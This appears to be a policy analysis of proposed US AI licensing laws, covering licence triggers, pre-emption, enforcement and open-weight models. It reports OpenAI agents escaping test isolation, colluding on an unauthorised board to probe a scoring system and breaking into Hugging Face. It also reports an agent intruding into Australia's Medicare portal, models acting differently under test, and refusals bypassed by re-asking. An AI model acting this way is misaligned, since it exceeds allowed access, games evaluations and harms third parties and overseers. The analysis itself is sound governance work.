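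The sponsors have already narrowed the wording. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human capabilities across "a broad range" of domains. Their press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed humans across "most" domains. ControlAI praised the other half of the definition, on overthrowing the federal government, because it targets AI that could cause extinction without predicting how such a system would work. That is an advantage over a list of technical features, which could soon be out of date. But nobody can safely and directly test whether a system could overthrow a government, so prosecutors would have to rely on indirect evidence.

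The bill therefore also lists "precursor characteristics", such as an AI system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Crowell & Moring's list of criteria includes speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. Evaluators can test for most of these, which makes them better criteria for a licence than superintelligence itself.

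Some existing models may already meet the bill's precursors, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, which favours business-friendly AI laws, told reporters that some executives might say they had already passed the bill's threshold, which would make it a de facto ban on AI. He also thought the penalties were poorly defined and probably unconstitutional. The bill's effect depends heavily on whether a precursor triggers a ban or closer scrutiny. Casar described a ban on systems that display precursors, while Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. A broad list would do limited harm if a precursor led to closer testing, but if it made a model illegal, the department would need to set a minimum level for each ability, because nearly any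 capable chatbot can deceive someone.

Trump has made the vocabulary more confusing by ordering federal documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Federal law and the states

The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would both pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave them free to protect consumers and children. Its sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state rules, which would address companies' complaint about overlapping state reports.

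Pre-emption would also stop states from acting when Congress does not. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws while Congress was still debating. If CFATS, the chemical security law that lapsed in 2023, had barred state rules, nothing might have replaced it until the states could legislate again. Congress could reduce this risk by making the bar on state laws expire whenever the federal duties do.

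Many Democrats would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. Some Republicans have also opposed pre-emption, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* considers pre-emption by Congress far less likely after the November 2026 elections. That could make a federal safety law harder to pass, because the industry's main gain from one would be freedom from state rules.

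### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would still need four Republicans. Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone is present. Reaching those totals would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has little chance of getting that many votes. The Los Angeles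 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but described it as unlikely to pass even before the elections.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want federal charters for AI companies, like those for banks, and others prefer enforceable standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee that received both Senate bills, favours such standards, with independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI to be the top priority from the first day. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until safeguards are in place. Ted Lieu plans one that would let the homeland security secretary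 shut down AI systems that cause certain catastrophes.

On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus yet on which ideas could become law. Public opinion may help the sponsors, since 64 per cent of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast. The National Law Review expects bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act to fare best under the Senate's 60-vote rule. A safety measure could also pass as part of the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which Trump would find harder to veto than a law on AI alone.

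## Deciding which AI models need a licence, and at what stage

Any AI licensing law has to say which models need a licence and when the developer must have it. Legislators can base the requirement on training compute, on what a model can do in tests, or on the size of the developer. The table compares the three.

| | Training compute | Tested capability | Size of the developer |
|--|--|--|--|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | What the model can do, or help a person do | Yearly spending or revenue |
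| When the developer knows | Before training, as an estimate | After at least part of the training | Before training, from its accounts |
| What it misses | Small specialised models; gains from longer running time | Abilities that testers do not look for or fail to draw out | Dangerous models from small developers |
| How a developer could game it | Leave some work out of the count; copy a larger model's abilities | Test less, or test badly | Split spending between companies |

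### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

In SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, the California legislature used compute and cost to define which models were covered. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

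SB 1047 would have required developers to write their own safety plans and hire an auditor every year, but not to get a licence. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An earlier draft came closer to a capability trigger. It defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable such harms when they would be significantly harder to cause without the model, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The definition included abilities that appeared only after fine-tuning.

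Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

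Newsom's point about small models is correct, but it is a reason to add a second trigger rather than drop the first. President Biden's 2023 order did this with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Newsom's point about settings is weaker, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever its owner installs it. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires much less of developers, so covering the wrong models does less damage, but its threshold still misses small models.

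### What a count of operations leaves out

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

In the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by running for longer on each question. This uses more inference compute, the computing a model needs to produce answers after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A threshold based on training does not measure how long a customer runs the model on each question.

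Developers can also reuse the work that went into a larger model. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier language model's performance for about 3 per cent of the training compute. SB 1047 covered modified copies of a large model, but a distilled model has new weights and is not a copy. Fine-tuning also takes little compute, typically less than 1 per cent of the amount used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

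Even an honest developer may not know which operations count towards the threshold. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^25 operations to teach a model to predict text, 1.5 × 10^25 to refine it, and 10^25 to generate artificial training data with another model. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 without the operations used to generate data and 1.05 × 10^26 with them, so the model crosses the threshold only if they count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar doubts about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning after release. A regulator could settle these questions by publishing counting rules, but it would have to revise them as training methods changed.

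### How fast a compute threshold wears out

As developers find better algorithms and data, they need less compute to reach the same capability. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will need, after t years:

10^26 ÷ r^t

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that first required 10^26 operations would require about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the EU's presumption threshold of 10^25.

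A newer estimate is twice as fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives e^1.77, or about 6. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would need 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and 4.6 × 10^23 after three.

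This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 family implies a fourfold fall each year and the LLaMA 3.1 family a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1, meaning no erosion, to 50.

Other estimates are higher still. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates about sixtyfold by looking at the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. That estimate depends partly on subjective weights given to the different levels.

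| Yearly fall | Source of the estimate | Needed after 2 years | Needed after 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
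| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

All these estimates share some weaknesses. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to guess it. Developers may also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the published estimates do not fully count improvements in the later stages of training, which makes progress look slower.

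Small developers may not benefit as much as these averages suggest. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also help large runs most, the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall more slowly for someone with few chips. But those experiments were billions of times smaller than a frontier training run, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

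Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while missing newer, more efficient models that can do what a model trained with 10^26 operations once did.

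A regulator has to decide which of these problems to fix. After two years, it would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep covering only the frontier, or lower it to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering the same capability, assuming the compute needed for that capability falls threefold each year. The two figures differ by a factor of 225. A law against catastrophic misuse should lower the threshold, because a model that can help make a pathogen does not become safer when a better one appears.

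Lowering the threshold means many more developers need a licence. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. If training costs fall at that rate and algorithms also improve threefold each year, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost about $5 million in two years and $1.1 million in three. An agency that could examine ten large companies might then face hundreds of applicants.

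SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a fixed cost threshold, so lowering the compute threshold could not have brought in a dangerous model that cost $5 million. *The Closing Window* warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. It suggests restricting research that makes training more efficient, but in the United States, a ban on publishing such research would be the AI rule most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

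### What capability tests can show

A regulator could avoid erosion by testing what models can do. Cyberattacks are among the easier dangers to test, because evaluators can build a target and see whether the model breaks in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

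These results depend on how hard the tester tries. AISI gave each model 10 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and found that allowing 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent. If a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no success is 70 per cent with one attempt and about 3 per cent with ten. A law that relied on such a test would have to specify the token budget and the number of attempts, or a developer could pass by testing too little. The simulated network also had no defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could take over a well-protected company.

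Biological risks are harder to test, because the question is usually how much a model helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

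The result is therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of success. This trial would not be enough for a licence applicant that had to prove its model gave novices no dangerous help, or for an agency that had to prove the model did. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which developers had already surpassed when the results came out. An agency that demanded a new trial for every model would add months to each decision.

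General tests can run out of difficult questions. METR, a non-profit research group, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16. A licence threshold of 10 hours could still work, since the test only has to show that a model is above it, but nobody could enforce a threshold of 40 hours until someone built harder tasks.

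Models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would subject them to the law's duties. Toh and Jain (2026) offer a partial answer in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They would sort models into three tiers, with increasingly strict conditions on who may use them. They could place a model in a higher tier until its developer supplied the missing safety evidence, so a developer that avoided testing would then face stricter rules. Toh and Jain would use compute only to set a minimum tier, and would rely mainly on dangerous-capability tests to decide which models belong in the highest tier.

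### Companies' own capability thresholds

Several AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI commits to having safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

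OpenAI first applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, as *Path to Astra* explains, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The released version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

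The case shows that a developer can act on a capability threshold before being certain that a model has crossed it. The developer also keeps a lot of discretion, since OpenAI wrote the definition, judged whether Astra met it, and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Under a licensing law, an agency would decide at least whether the safeguards were good enough.

Most companies' policies are too vague for a regulator to adopt as they stand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, or said that the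 company "may consider" a pause. A company that adopted the best practice from each of its rivals would have scored 54 per cent.

The scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy says. But a regulator can only enforce what is written. Stelling and colleagues note that even under SB 53, it is unclear what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework.

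A regulator could borrow AI companies' definitions of dangerous capabilities, which would save years of work. It would need to choose one definition for everyone, since a company that sets its own threshold can raise it when a model gets close. It would also have to name the tests, say who runs them, and decide what happens when the results are unclear. OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm the Critical level after saying that it could not rule it out. A statute could require developers to treat a model as over the threshold during such a period.

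### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, much as American law regulates large banks, instead of defining which models are dangerous. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

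Spending changes more slowly than technology, and legislators without technical training can understand it. A spending test would also cover start-ups with little revenue, which the tests in California and New York miss. Once a company is covered, the rules can apply to everything it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that guards its models well but lets a foreign government steal the method for training them. Another company might run hundreds of small models together, none above a compute threshold.

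A developer could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat businesses under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that regulators would easily notice if one tried this. A rule that adds up spending across related companies would work like a chemical threshold that counts all of one owner's stock, wherever the owner keeps it.

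The more serious weakness is that a small developer might build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest companies. Training costs are falling, so this could happen soon. If a capability that costs $100 million today costs $1.1 million in three years, a developer could reach it by spending about a thousandth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. A size trigger is therefore a good way to supervise the companies that reach new capabilities first, but it does little to control those capabilities once smaller developers can reach them too.

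### Training, internal use or release

The trigger also limits when a law can require a licence. Before training, nobody knows what a model will be able to do, so a law can rely only on planned compute or the size of the developer. Test results can be used only after the model exists.

The main argument for licensing training is that training is much easier to control than use. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. However, licensing this early would delay many models that turn out to be harmless.

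A licence to release a model can be based on much better evidence and slows research less, but it does nothing about harm the model causes before release, as happened in July 2026.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried it out.

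A licence due only at release would not have applied to this test. A licence due when a company first used a model in its own business would not have applied either, if the law exempted testing. SB 1047 had such an exemption. It required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before using it for anything beyond training and "reasonable evaluation". Developers could therefore have run a dangerous test first, although a court might have found that a test which let agents reach outside computers was not reasonable.

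SB 1047 also required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against unauthorised access and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and have a written safety plan. These duties would have covered the model during testing. OpenAI's stricter safeguards for models in development applied only at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not assign that level to any model until seven weeks after the break-in.

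A model must be tested to find out whether it is dangerous, but a dangerous model can do harm during the test. Pathogen law allows a similar risk in diagnostic laboratories, provided that they report any listed agent they find and promptly destroy or transfer it. AI law cannot rely on the same solution, because nobody can verify that a developer has destroyed a model. It would have to make testing safer by requiring isolated computers, people who watch what the model does, and a quick way to stop it.

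A legislature could therefore attach different duties to each stage. Large developers, and anyone planning a training run above a compute threshold, would have to register and meet security standards before training. They would have to test the model during training, and again before connecting it to the internet or letting it work unsupervised inside the company. If it crossed a defined capability threshold, they would need permission to proceed. Most research would not be delayed, and officials would not have to judge a model's abilities before it was trained. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had a legal duty to contain its agents in July, though the containment could still have failed.

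The developer of a closed model can keep changing it after release, so the law would also have to say which changes need fresh approval. Requiring a new licence for every adjustment would overwhelm the agency, while a permanent licence would leave large improvements unreviewed. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring large developers to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and to report separately before any decision likely to increase capability substantially. An agency could use those reports to decide when to test a model again, without having to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

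## Finding unlicensed models and enforcing the rules

A developer who never applies for a licence can ignore even well-chosen triggers unless officials find the model. Nuclear inspectors have two advantages in this kind of search. Plutonium and uranium emit radiation, which a detector can sometimes pick up through a container wall. Each gram can also be in only one place, so theft leaves a shortfall that staff may notice when they next weigh the stock.

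Model weights emit nothing that inspectors could detect. A thief can copy them without altering the original, so an inventory of the developer's files would show nothing missing. One terabyte of weights, roughly the size of the leading open models, takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and every copy works as well as the original.

### Chips and power as a signature

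Supporters of licensing therefore propose looking for the equipment instead of the file. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training is easy to detect because it needs so much hardware. He thought the largest training run of 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. The supply chain is also narrow. Many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

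The case for detecting training runs by their heat and electricity use is convincing for the very largest runs, since nobody can hide a five-gigawatt data centre. But heat and electricity show only that chips are running. A data centre can draw much the same power whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Smaller runs are much harder to detect. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. The model scored about 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, slightly above Grok 4, which xAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10^26 operations, but calls this figure speculative. If both figures are right, Moonshot matched Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the training compute. About 1,900 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent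 of their maximum speed could finish a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in 90 days. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 3 megawatts, less than a thousandth of Belfield's figure.

A developer can also rent chips from several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of the work. Slow connections between sites make this inefficient. But Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if algorithms improved significantly.

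Distillation also hides compute, because the developer benefits from the larger model's training run without needing the chips for it. The company that owns the larger model may notice an unusual volume of questions, but a regulator watching data centres would not. But distillation may not transfer all of the larger model's abilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) announced a joint British and American government test of a later Moonshot model. Kimi K3 beat an earlier open-weight leader, GLM-5.2, at exploiting software flaws but did far worse than the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why.

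Monitoring chips can help officials find companies that are building new frontier models, but it is little help in finding out who has a copy of an existing one, because a thief can get a model without training it. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argued in December 2026 that China's government may already be stealing weights from American companies, though he offered no direct evidence.

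### What each check can prove

**Chip records.** A register would give each advanced chip a number and record its owner and location. It would show who had enough chips for a large training run, but not how they used them, and it would miss smuggled chips. Belfield proposes checking the register with random audits and barring companies that break the rules from acquiring more chips. US export licences already record approved sales of certain chips abroad. The federal duty to report large computing clusters ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

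A cloud company can check who is renting its chips and how many they use, but a customer can hide behind a shell company, like those GAO investigators used to buy radioactive material. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a licence, customer checks and hardware tracking at any data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. About 100 H100 chips can do that, but they would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 operations. Such a low threshold makes it harder to split a training run among small providers, but it also covers many businesses that could never train a frontier model. The Commerce Department proposed customer checks for foreign users of American cloud services in January 2024 and had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

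A developer's training logs record how long each run lasted, which chips it used and how the weights changed. An inspector can test a log by repeating a short stretch of the training from saved weights and comparing the results. This can show that the developer described that run honestly, but it can't rule out other runs. To do that, the inspector has to account for all the time the chips were available, much as a nuclear plant accounts for its uranium.

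The method has the same weakness at large sites. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the logs left 5 per cent of that time unexplained, those 10.8 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed, so the developer could have used them to train a model above the EU's threshold.

Belfield describes a proposal to narrow this gap by sending coded challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would not learn what it was computing. The European Commission can already demand information from developers, but neither routine log inspections nor chip challenges are standard practice. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up development of such verification tools.

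**Embedded evaluators**, specialists who work inside a company, can examine models before release and watch how staff use them. They could have seen OpenAI's agents misbehaving during a test, which a check at release would have missed. But they can inspect only the systems the company shows them, and they cannot help find unknown developers. The EU, California and New York do not require them. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended them, and the FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers similar access to the largest American developers.

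**Audits.** An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, so an audit is limited by what the company promised and what the auditor can access. The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to outside audits. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no technical standards for the audits, names no auditors and assigns no agency to supervise them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company for breaking a public promise.

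AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, published a scale with four levels of assurance, the highest of which could support a treaty. Outside testing today roughly matches the lowest level, with limited testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

Companies may also choose lenient auditors. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their loans, and could go to a competitor if an agency was too strict. Scholl also notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fee.

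**Whistleblowers.** An employee may reveal a training run that the company has hidden from everyone else. The report is a lead rather than proof, and it requires someone who knows about the run and is willing to risk reporting it. California's SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers at AI companies. Wiblin sees signs that similar federal protections could win large majorities in Congress.

### What Australia was not told

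Without these checks, officials depend on what developers choose to report. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows how much they can miss. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline, in Australian time, from documents that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|--|--|--|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 0 |
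| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

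According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI wrote in its email, which Information Age quotes in the timeline, that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The government had not noticed the intrusion. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. As with West Fertilizer's ammonium nitrate, the officials responsible did not know there was anything to investigate.

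Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, if it had covered a breach this minor, would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email. It would not have affected the previous 54 days, when OpenAI may not have known about the breach either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company found the breach while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack.

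A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor. OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests, and it told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia, but the committee could not check this independently. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering.

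### How long a licence could hold a capability back

Even if regulators found every American developer, developers elsewhere could still publish a similar model. The time this takes roughly indicates how long licensing closed models could keep a capability out of general circulation. Researchers measure it by finding an older closed model that performs as well as a new open-weight one and comparing the release dates. Epoch AI did this for general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, cover only cyber capability.

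| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|--|--|--|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attack on a simulated company network | Nearly 7 months for the best open model |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so the lag had shortened. It considers its network tests weaker evidence than its separate tasks because it has fewer network tests.

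Other tests produce different estimates of how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. But the testing company Vals found a small gap on two simulated networks in November 2026. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 per cent of the goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. On the harder network, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21.

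The next few months could test these estimates. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, took over a well-secured simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the largest recent jumps.

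A few months can be useful if defenders spend them repairing software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. But a licence could waste some of that time. If open models were five months behind and a review held back a closed model for two months, defenders would have only three months with the better tool before attackers had something similar. Defenders would lose less time if the open developers depended on distilling the closed model, because those developers would have to wait for its release too.

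A licence for open-weight models could hold a capability back longer, but the developers of GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi are Chinese, and an American law could restrict their US business without stopping them from publishing elsewhere. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

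### After the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and the model's built-in safeguards may be weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

Regulators can still make the model harder to get and run. They could ask websites to remove the file, which would deter casual users but not someone with a private copy. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to suspicious customers. This would work best in the first months, while the model needed expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

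Protecting the things an attacker would need or target may be more effective. DNA suppliers can screen orders whether or not the customer used an AI model. Software companies can deliver security fixes faster, which has become more urgent because a published fix also reveals the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox browser releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

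Open models help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. But defenders often need longer to act on what they learn. A hospital, for example, cannot replace its systems as quickly as a criminal can change tactics.

### Fines, suspension and prison

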